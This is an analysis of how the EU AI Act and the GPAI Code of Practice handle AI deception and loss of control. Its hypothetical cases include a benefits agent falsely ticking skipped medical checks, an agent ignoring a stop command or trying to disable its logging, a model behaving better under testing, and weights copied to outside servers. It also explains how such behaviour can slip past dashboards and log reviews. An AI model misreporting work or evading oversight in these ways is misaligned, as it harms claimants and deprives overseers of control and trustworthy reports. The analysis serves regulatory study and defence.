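Article 9(2) requires providers to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using a system for its intended purpose. Researchers have published many examples of models deceiving their users or developers. If that makes deception reasonably foreseeable, a provider arguably has to test for it, though the wording can also be read another way.

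On the broader reading, a risk is "reasonably foreseeable" if a competent provider should expect it, whether or not this provider did. Under Article 8(1), compliance must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI, so a software company could not ignore the research. Some of the evidence comes from ordinary use, including the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected. Article 9 also covers this kind of harm, since a claimant can lose timely support while staff use the agent as intended.

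Recital 37 of the European Union's 2026 amending regulation gives this reading some further support. It lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, alongside bias, poor robustness and lack of transparency.

The narrower reading relies on other words in the same articles. Article 9(2) concerns risks that the particular system can pose in its intended use, and a laboratory scenario in which a model sabotages research is little evidence of how a system would sort disability claims. Uuk and colleagues also gave the evidence a low grade, so it is doubtful that it is "generally acknowledged".

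Article 9(3) gives providers another argument, because it limits the duty to risks they can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. A software company, for example, cannot retrain a laboratory's model. Recital 37 also has limited force. As a recital, it helps to interpret the AI Act but does not create a duty by itself, and it mainly explains how the Act fits with product safety law. Behaviour can also be unpredictable without being deceptive.

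The broader reading seems right for simple concealment, such as an agent reporting work it has not done. Published cases make such false reports easy to foresee in an agent that completes checklists. Article 9(3) doesn't excuse the software company from addressing this risk, because the company can easily reduce it by comparing each tick with the record of opened files.

The narrower reading is more convincing for a model that pursues a long-term aim and hides it from testers. A small software company has no generally accepted test for this behaviour, and could do little about a positive result except choose another model. The legal duty to check for this behaviour is therefore the least certain, even though it could do the most damage.

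The duties for Annex III systems begin in December 2027, so market surveillance authorities and courts cannot settle the point by enforcing them before then. The Commission could clarify it earlier in the guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 that Article 96 requires it to issue. Even a clear duty would not establish how thoroughly a provider has to test, because Article 9 does not set a minimum number or difficulty of tests.

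### The state of the standards

Harmonised standards could fill in some of this detail. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard against the Act and, if it passes, has its reference published in the Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

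The first harmonised standard under the EU AI Act, EN 18286, covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as its adoption date and 14 October as the date it took effect as a harmonised standard. The Commission announced the publication on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, while the standard was still a draft, that "quality" in it means compliance with the whole Act. A company could therefore have excellent procedures for managing the risks it has listed without having listed deception as one of them.

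The risk management standard matters more for deception, and it is not finished. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, went out to national members for comment in May 2026. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists it as still in development, and its list of major published standards includes none on robustness. The draft logging standard reached the same comment stage in May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives its planned publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before the Annex III duties start.

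Deceptive and agentic behaviour do not appear in the titles of these documents or in the short description of the logging draft's scope. This is weak evidence about whether the documents cover such behaviour, because it would more naturally appear in the detailed lists of hazards and test methods. Under a useful risk management standard, providers of agents would check a system's reports against an independent record of what it did.

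Such a test may be hard to add quickly. The standards are already late, with their deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that can skip the final vote when the comment stage ends positively. In that case, they leave any comments for the next version. If a national member used the comment stage to ask for a test for concealed failures, the test might not appear until that version.

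In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

The software company can use internal control even if no standard exists, but it must then describe in the technical file how it met each requirement. Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications if standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights, provided that no standard is expected within a reasonable time.

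### Agentic AI and the AI Office

The 2026 amendments also added a list of codes that show which kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. Code AIH 0401 covers emerging technologies that no other code covers, "including Agentic AI". This implies that assessing an agent takes particular expertise, but the code is not specific to agents and does not prescribe any test. It is also irrelevant to the benefits agent, which never goes to a notified body.

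The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a model from the same provider or from a company in the same group, with exceptions that include Annex I products and critical infrastructure. If a system under its supervision needs a third-party assessment before sale, the AI Office is also responsible for that assessment, which the Commission entrusts to notified bodies. This will mainly affect biometric systems, since most Annex III systems use internal control.

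If the AI laboratory sold the benefits agent itself, it would still use internal control, but the AI Office could order it to provide access to the agent and explain how the agent works. The AI Office also supervises general-purpose models, so it could compare the agent's technical file with the laboratory's evaluations of the model. It would therefore be more likely to spot a known tendency to deceive than a national authority that had only the software company's file.

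### Systems already on sale

The exemption for systems already on the market also covers conformity assessment. According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, the exemption applies to a "type and model" of system. A company that lawfully sells one copy before 2 December 2027 can therefore keep selling copies of the same design without an assessment, though only until August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

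Updates raise a similar problem for systems that have already passed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the software company replaced the agent's underlying model with one that skips more checks, it should need a new assessment. But the company might argue that it had planned for model updates in its original file, or that the new model still met every threshold. It might not learn that the change had affected compliance unless it repeated the tests.

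### What the model's maker passes on

The software company depends on the laboratory for much of what it knows about the model. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum information that the maker of a general-purpose model must give to companies that build on it. The list includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, input and output formats, licence and training data, but not the results of tests for deception or sabotage.

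The Act does require some laboratories to record such results. Article 55 contains the main duty to evaluate models with systemic risk, and Annex XI requires their makers to document their evaluation strategies and results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing and the steps they took to align the model. But this documentation is intended for the authorities, so the laboratory could have seen its model falsely report that it had completed work and still have given the software company everything on the Annex XII list.

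Article 25(4) may fill part of this gap. It requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 version expressly mentions suppliers of AI models and makes breaches punishable by fines. The software company could therefore ask for the laboratory's results on false reporting as part of the contract. But it would have to know what to ask for, and a small customer may have little power to negotiate. The article also leaves trade secret protection intact.

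A stronger duty applies when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must share "known limitations and failure modes" and, where relevant, give targeted access for testing. This would help if the software company had adapted a general assistant that the laboratory sold, but it fits the benefits case less well because the company built its own agent on a model. The original provider can also avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

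The software company can also read whatever the laboratory publishes, such as Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. These may warn it about a model's general tendencies, but they will not show how the model behaves when given an hourly target and a 200-page medical file.

### The benefits agent under internal control

Assume that the agent counts as a system for evaluating people's eligibility for public benefits, one of the uses in Annex III. A company taking a minimal approach lists three risks: wrong priorities, biased rankings and inaccurate summaries. It tests the agent on the 1,000 old claims and gets the same 99.9 percent. It confirms that case officers can override the agent and that the stop button works. The agent keeps logs, the quality manual is complete and the technical file matches the development process. The company signs the declaration and sells the agent, which still skips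 medical checks.

The company may have acted honestly and, on the narrower reading of Article 9, legally. The agency then receives instructions that give a high accuracy figure, and it will probably use that figure in its FRIA, so the gap in the provider's testing carries over into the deployer's assessment.

A more careful company adds false reporting to its list of risks. It collects 300 files with long attachments, sets the agent a demanding hourly target and compares the ticks with the record of opened files. If the agent skips one medical check in ten, the company will find about 30 false ticks. It could then have separate software add the tick once the agent has opened the evidence. The agent could still open a file and ignore its contents, so the company would also need to compare some summaries with the originals.

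This would work well for an ordinary shortcut. It would be less reliable if the model recognised the old claims as a test and completed every check. The company could reduce that risk by testing the agent with the benefits agency on live claims, which would give the model fewer clues that it was in a test. Articles 9(7) and 60 allow this before a sale under certain safeguards, but the law does not require it.

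### How well the procedure meets the four conditions

Conformity assessment goes further than the FRIA in one important respect, because it would require the supplier of the water company's safety agent to assess and test the agent. But it applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models as such. A laboratory that uses a new model to write code or do its own safety research would not normally need a conformity assessment, even though sabotage there could be especially serious.

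Whether testing elicits concealment depends on how the provider reads Article 9. The required tests could easily reveal careless or frequent concealment, particularly if the provider includes difficult cases and checks them against independent records. A provider that tests only normal performance would probably miss rare concealment. Neither approach would reliably catch a model that behaves better when it is being tested.

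The software company has good access to its own agent, including its instructions, tool calls and logs, but it may know little about the laboratory's model. A notified body has stronger formal powers, but if it asked for the model's parameters, a company that uses the model through a laboratory's online service would not have them.

The assessment comes before the sale, so a finding can protect every future customer, and the software company can fix the agent before any claimant loses money. But the assessment comes after any use the laboratory makes of the underlying model internally.

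## Post-market monitoring and incident reporting

Once the benefits agency starts using its agent on real claims, it must monitor the agent and tell the software company about problems. The company must collect data on the agent's performance and report certain kinds of harm to the national market surveillance authority. This monitoring produces evidence from real claimants and workloads, which was not available for either of the earlier assessments. But an agent could conceal a great deal before it caused a harm that the company had to report.

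### What the agency notices and the company collects

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor a high-risk system by following the provider's instructions for use, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the provider and the authorities of any risks or incidents. If the provider instructs the agency to watch for slow responses and badly ranked claims, its staff have no particular reason to compare the agent's ticks with the files the agent opened.

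The logs may also be out of reach. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, a deployer has to keep only the logs "under their control". If the agent runs on the software company's servers, the agency may hold only summaries and ticks. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy, but they often cannot prove that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

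Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the software company, as the provider, must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime. The data can come from deployers or other sources, except for sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. The company must be able to use the data to assess whether the agent still meets the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

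Monitoring checks compliance with those requirements, so a company that read them narrowly before the sale, and decided that concealed shortcuts were not a foreseeable risk, will probably not look for such shortcuts afterwards. Suppose its dashboard shows the share of claims with all six ticks, the average time per claim and how often case officers override the agent. An agent that skips a check and ticks it anyway keeps the completion rate at 100 percent and shortens the average time. The override rate does not change, because the case officer sees nothing to correct, so the deceptive agent looks slightly better on this dashboard than an honest one.

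Article 72 goes beyond a single system in one respect, by requiring the provider to analyse, where relevant, how its system interacts with other AI systems. If the agency used a second AI tool to choose files for audit, the company would arguably have to check whether the benefits agent took more shortcuts on files the tool never picked.

The Act originally gave the Commission the power to set a binding template for the provider's monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendment removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The European Union explains in Recital 41 that this lets providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility is useful because a good plan for an agent would differ greatly from one for a credit-scoring formula. But a binding template could have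 required every provider of an agent to compare what the agent reports with what it does, which a voluntary template can only recommend.

### When an event becomes a serious incident

The company has to report only serious incidents, which Article 3(49) defines as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to one of four kinds of harm (quoted in full in the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*). The Commission published draft guidance on the definition in September 2025. The table takes the draft's thresholds from Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) and adds invented cases that would probably fall below them.

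| Harm in Article 3(49) | Threshold in the draft guidance | Case that probably falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or serious harm to health | Includes hospitalisation, temporary or permanent impairment and serious psychological conditions | A hospital's triage system hides a skipped check, but a nurse spots the symptoms in time |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Restoring service takes a long time, for example because the operator must rebuild equipment | A water company's agent ignores a stop command until staff cut its power |
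| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | Serious violations that affect many people | One claimant waits months because the agent skipped the medical evidence |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | For property, the owner can no longer use it as intended, and the damage exceeds 5 percent of the purchase price | An agent tries to wipe a company's servers, but access controls block it |

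The waterworks case is the most worrying of these because the agent evaded oversight by ignoring a stop command. But staff regained control quickly, so the disruption was reversible and the provider has no serious incident to report. Other laws may still require a report. Where an EU infrastructure law already imposes equivalent reporting duties, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

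The draft has a much broader test for causation. An AI output can count as a cause even if it leads to harm only through a later human decision, provided that people used the system as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Freshfields cites the draft's example of a system that wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, so that a condition goes unnoticed. The benefits case is similar because the case officer makes the decision but relies on a misleading summary. If a claimant ran out of money for medicine and ended up in hospital, the company might have to report that single case.

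Several hundred late payments, however, might not qualify. They would have to breach EU law, and national law sets most of the rules on disability benefits. The company would find it harder to deny a breach if the delays amounted to sex discrimination, which EU law prohibits in many statutory benefits. This could happen if women's medical files tended to be longer. Even then, someone would have to notice that the delays had a common cause. An agency that treats each late payment as a separate clerical mistake will miss the serious violation.

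Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* makes the related criticism that the draft focuses on single failures by single agents and assumes each incident has one simple cause. The point about causes seems overstated, since the draft accepts indirect ones. Its objection to the focus on single failures is stronger, because the damage from concealed shortcuts is likely to accumulate.

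All these thresholds are provisional. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written shortly before that date, reported that the Commission had not yet published it. The Commission appears not to have done so by early December either.

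### Deadlines and follow-up

As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused a serious incident, or that this is reasonably likely. There are also outer limits, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement", meaning a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states
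- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident.

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. This suits suspected deception, because it can take weeks to work out what an agent did and whether it hid its actions.

Concealment can also keep the reporting period from starting. The agency may know that it paid a claimant late without knowing that the agent contributed. On a natural reading of the reporting rule, nobody is aware of a serious incident until someone connects the delay to the agent, so a well-hidden failure could go unreported for years without anyone missing a deadline.

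If the agency makes that connection and the harm is serious enough, it must tell the company immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance. If the company does not answer within another 24 hours, the agency must report the harm itself.

The company must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the agent in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples include replacing components and modifying log files. This rule is especially valuable in cases of deception, because an engineer who finds a false tick will want to rewrite the agent's instructions straight away, and nobody may be able to reproduce the behaviour afterwards. However, the duty falls on the software company, not the AI laboratory, which could withdraw that version of the model in the meantime.

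The market surveillance authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect them, which can then request documents under Article 77. National authorities report every serious incident to the Commission. If companies name the underlying model, this could reveal a pattern that no single authority would see, such as AI agents in four countries making the same false reports. When the AI Office supervises a system, the provider reports to it instead of to the national authority.

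### Do these duties apply yet?

The 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III among the rules for high-risk systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems* lists them as in force since then for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check do not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The deployer's duties also start on those dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

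Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market, which for now means every high-risk system on sale, so the earlier date probably has no practical effect. But lawmakers chose to postpone three particular sections and could easily have added Articles 72 and 73, which suggests they meant those articles to apply from the earlier date. A cautious provider would therefore already monitor and report, but authorities can hardly count on providers to do so.

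Some providers would also struggle to find the right authority. In late July 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum found that several member states had not yet appointed authorities for certain AI systems. Only five member states had notified the Commission of a final single point of contact.

### Near misses

The European Commission describes incident reporting as "an early warning system" for harmful patterns, but the warning may come late for covert behaviour. Suppose the benefits agent tries to switch off its own logging and fails because it lacks permission. The attempt would be much better evidence of oversight evasion than a late payment, but it harms nobody, so it is not a serious incident.

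*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. This is a working definition, and the paper does not suggest that regulators could apply it as it stands.

The Act has a second reporting route that could cover some near misses. Deployers must pass on risks as well as incidents. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authorities. An attempt to disable logging could reveal such a risk. But the provider must make that judgment itself, and if its access controls blocked the attempt, it may conclude that its safeguards worked. The separate reports on the most capable general-purpose models can include data on near misses, as act legal's *Serious incident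 reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but only where there is a likely connection to a serious incident.

Civil aviation collects reports of dangerous events even when no one is harmed. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others must report events that may pose a significant safety risk, including near collisions, normally within 72 hours. They can report lesser events voluntarily. Airlines must analyse the reports, and the regulation largely protects people from punishment for honest mistakes they report. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the aviation regulator and removes names before sharing what it learns.

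The basic reasoning behind near-miss reporting in aviation carries over well to AI. Near collisions are far more common than collisions, so an aviation authority can learn from them before anyone dies. If the benefits agent handles 3,000 claims a week and, on one in a thousand, ticks the medical check as done without doing it, it produces about 150 false ticks a year. Perhaps one or two of those put somebody in hospital, so an authority that receives reports only of the hospital cases has very little to learn from.

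Protecting people who report incidents would also help. A case officer who has approved hundreds of summaries without opening a file has a reason not to report the first false tick, because doing so could expose their own failure to check.

However, near misses are easier to detect and verify in aviation than in AI. A pilot who narrowly misses another aircraft usually knows it, and radar keeps a record that the crew cannot change. The case officer does not know that a tick is false, and the software that produced the tick may also have produced the record. A near-miss rule for AI would therefore achieve little without independent logs. It would also need a fairly short list of reportable events, such as attempts to disable logging or use credentials without permission, because a duty to report every odd output would overwhelm the authorities.

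### The advantage of watching real use

Monitoring is still valuable because a model in everyday use has less reason to think it is being tested, so its behaviour is better evidence of what it does when it expects no scrutiny. The benefits agent also encounters long attachments, poor scans and hourly targets that testers would otherwise have to think of in advance, and a rare behaviour has thousands of chances to appear.

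Some evidence suggests that people notice covert behaviour while using AI systems. The incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected came from users' posts, and most of those users were presumably not looking for deception. Outsiders can also detect incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face detected a break-in by AI agents and disclosed it five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were behind it.

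How much monitoring finds depends heavily on how people use the logs. Suppose there is one false tick per thousand claims, and the agency checks 50 random files a month against the agent's log. It would have about a 45 percent chance of finding at least one false tick in a year. Software that compares every tick with the record of opened files would find about three in the first week, but someone has to think of making that comparison.

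A more capable model would be harder to catch. It might infer from its instructions that a supervisor reads the logs, and open files it then ignores so that the logs show no problem. A company with access to the model's written reasoning could check it for signs of this.

### From the first skipped check to a possible report

Suppose the software company first sells the agent in January 2028, after the Annex III duties have begun, and the agency starts using it on 1 March.

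| Date in 2028 | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | The agent skips the medical evidence in a 200-page file, ticks the check and places an urgent claim in the low-priority queue | The log records that the agent did not open the evidence, but nobody reads it |
| Early June | The company reviews three months of data | Every claim has six ticks, so the company sees no problem |
| 20 July | The claimant complains about the delay | The agency looks into a late payment |
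| 14 August | A member of staff reads the file, checks the log and finds the false tick | The agency informs the company of a risk |
| 9 September | The log of the skipped check is six months old | The agency may delete it |

After hearing from the agency, the company searches the logs and finds about 70 more false ticks since March. Whether it must report a serious incident still depends on what happened to the claimants. If they were paid late but suffered no serious harm to their health, and the delays did not clearly breach EU law, the company could reasonably decide that it has no serious incident to report. It would still have to consider whether the agent presents a risk under Article 20.

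Suppose the member of staff also learns on 14 August that the claimant spent a week in hospital after running out of money for medicine. A causal link is at least reasonably likely, so the company has until 29 August to report. If it reports on that day, the authority must act by 5 September. The report will describe a malfunction and a harm to health, but it may not mention deception, because the company can honestly call false ticks a software error unless it has examined when and why the agent produces them.

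If the claimant had complained in October instead, the agency might already have deleted the log. Without the log, the agency could have shown that the payment was late and the summary incomplete, but not whether the agent had opened the evidence. An investigator would probably have blamed poor summarising.

A more careful company would compare ticks with opened files every week. It would find the false ticks in early March and correct the claimant's place in the queue before the delay did any damage. This is the best result for the claimant, but it might produce no incident report, so other companies that had built agents on the same model could keep selling them without learning of the problem.

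### The four questions after a sale

These duties cover high-risk systems on the market. They would apply to the benefits agent and the water company's agent, but not to a coding agent in a private firm or a model that a laboratory is still testing internally.

Monitoring does best at elicitation, because ordinary work creates pressures that testers might not think of. It works less well for behaviour that needs an unusual opportunity. An agent that would misuse an administrator's password may behave perfectly for years if it never comes across one.

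The software company has good access to records of the agent's behavior if it keeps detailed logs that the agent cannot edit. The agency depends on what the company shares. Neither has a right under Article 72 to see what the laboratory has learned from monitoring the same model elsewhere, even though the laboratory may be best placed to notice a recurring problem.

A finding in August is late for the claimant who applied in March, but it helps everyone who applies afterwards. A late finding doesn't help in this way if the first failure is also the last chance to intervene. If an agent copied itself to outside servers, the copying alone would not be one of the four harms in Article 3(49), so the company might have no serious incident to report until the copy caused damage.

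## The AI Act's separate duties for the most capable models

If the copy on those outside servers included the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model, the software company might still have nothing to report, but the laboratory that made the model probably would. EU law addresses loss of control through duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties apply whatever customers use the model for, and whether or not anyone assesses a particular system's effect on rights.

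### Which models count

Article 3(65) of the AI Act, in the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke, defines systemic risk in three parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
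- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the many products built on it.

Harm to fundamental rights is therefore part of the definition. The definition does not mention loss of control, but the European Commission's *Recital 110*, which explains the idea, refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence also covers harmful bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.

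Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations with numbers). The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that the model will meet it, so the notice may arrive while the model is still in training.

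Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold so that the duties continue to apply only to the most advanced models.

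### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 gives providers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyber threats.

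These duties have applied since August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Article 55 does not name any particular risk or test. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of this detail, and its Safety and Security chapter sets out a procedure that a company can follow to meet Article 55.

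### Identifying and testing for loss of control

A company that signs this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code defines loss of control by whether people can still "reliably" direct a model, and lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication and resistance to goal modification. The company then writes scenarios of how each risk could arise.

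The Code also lists capabilities and propensities that could make such a scenario possible. The capabilities include the ability "to evade human oversight", to automate AI research and to recognise an evaluation. The propensities include "misalignment with human intent", collusion with other models and "power-seeking". The Code's definition of deception covers behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others". The benefits agent's false ticks could meet this definition even without proof of a long-term aim.

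*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) criticises the Code for not defining loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. For AI that companies use internally, it defines loss of control more concretely, as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to internal code. A tester could check this directly, for example by trying to undo a change an agent had made. The Code leaves each company to work out what "reliably" means in practice.

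Testing must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Unlike the conformity assessment rules, the Code explicitly addresses models that behave differently when they are being tested. The company must minimise the risk of "model deception during model evaluations", such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. It must also test the model with the kinds of tools the model is likely to have in real use.

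Evaluators need adequate time and access. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Where appropriate, evaluators should see the model's written reasoning and internal activations (the intermediate results of its calculations), and test a version with as few safeguards as possible. Even then, a state-of-the-art test can miss deception by a model that recognises it is being tested.

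Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The company is exempt if it cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify for the second exemption, the model must score at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. This exemption saves work on minor releases, but a new model could be equally capable and more inclined to deceive. If the company's lighter tests did not reveal the change, the company could skip the outside evaluation that might have found it.

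### Deciding whether to go ahead

The company next estimates the probability and severity of each risk and compares the results with its own acceptance criteria. For loss of control, it must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not reached. A tier might begin when a model can disable its monitoring in a realistic test. The company must add a safety margin for uncertainties, including the possibility that its tests failed to bring out the model's full capabilities.

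Capability tiers handle risks of unknown probability better than the scoring methods for FRIAs, because a dangerous capability can trigger safeguards before anyone knows how often the model would use it. But they can miss a less capable model that has a strong tendency to conceal its mistakes. The Code allows companies to include propensities in the tiers but doesn't require it.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, objects that providers still choose what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She wants a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. Her claim that nobody compels providers to disclose them seems too strong in the case of signatories, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office. But companies can set their tiers at different points, which makes their judgements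 of what is "acceptable" hard to compare.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding with development, sale or use. It could retrain the model, monitor its outputs or restrict who has access. The security rules also treat a model as a possible insider threat. They call for sandboxes (isolated environments meant to contain the model) and other measures against a model that steals its own weights or sabotages training.

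Commercial pressure could affect all these decisions. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how companies should assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring that it is adequate. One way to satisfy the Code is to give the monitoring role to a senior executive who does not also run research or products. That executive would still work for the company, but would have less reason to dismiss a bad result that could delay a release.

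### Reports and incidents

The company sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, but the Code does not require it to wait for approval. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. It also covers evaluation results, how the testers elicited behaviour, and any reports from outside evaluators. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version on time and the full report up to 15 business days late.

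For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report every six months. It must update it sooner if something seriously undermines its case for accepting the risks, and the Code's examples of this include near misses. An agent's failed attempt to disable its logging could therefore require an earlier update, even though it harmed nobody.

The Code's deadlines for serious incidents largely match those for high-risk systems, but it adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including "(self-)exfiltration of model weights". This would cover the copy on the outside servers. A company could argue that it need not report a copy that has harmed nobody, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident takes precedence and lists only four kinds of harm. That argument looks weak, because it would defeat much of the purpose of the Code's explicit reference to self-exfiltration.

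### The laboratory tests its next model

Suppose the laboratory behind the benefits agent has signed the Code and is testing a successor model. It gives the model 1,000 simulated office tasks with long documents and tight targets. In 20 of the tasks, the model reports a skipped step as complete. The laboratory finds no sign that the model could disable monitoring or copy itself. It decides the model remains below its first tier for loss of control and releases it.

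The laboratory's Model Report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risk, so the 2 percent rate should appear there. The laboratory must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which help the AI Office check the scoring. But if the laboratory's scoring software had counted all 20 false reports as successes, a random sample of five would have only about a 10 percent chance of including one. The AI Office would need about 140 samples for a 95 percent chance. It can ask for more samples, but something would have to prompt it to do so.

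The Code does not require the laboratory to send the full report to the software company. But Article 53 of the Act requires the laboratory to give companies that build on its model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A known tendency to report unfinished work as done is arguably such a limitation, even though test results are not on the Act's minimum list of information to provide. If the laboratory withheld this information, the software company could complain to the AI Office under Article 89, but it would first have to find out about the omission.

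### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta had declined to sign. Meta is still not on the list, and neither are major Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

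Article 55 also binds companies that put a model with systemic risk on the EU market but have not signed the Code. They must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A company could use its own tests and definitions, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that these meet the legal duties. Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance, and Bertuzzi wrote that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

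### What the companies publish about loss of control

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* reports that some leading companies mention loss of control in their safety policies and system cards (public reports on a model's abilities and risks), but it finds no shared understanding of what the term means in practice. This makes it hard to compare one company's finding of low risk with another's.

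Anthropic's sabotage risk reports are more useful than a general promise to follow the Code because they describe specific pathways to harm that outsiders can challenge. Days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had publicly explained how its safety work fits the Code. Such an explanation helps readers see which procedures a company uses, but it is weaker evidence about a particular model than test results and examples of the model's behaviour.

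### Fundamental rights in the Code

Fundamental rights have a less secure place in the Code than loss of control. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess four specified risks, and fundamental rights are not among them. They are instead one of five broad types of risk that providers must consider when they look for further systemic risks, alongside public health, safety, public security and society as a whole.

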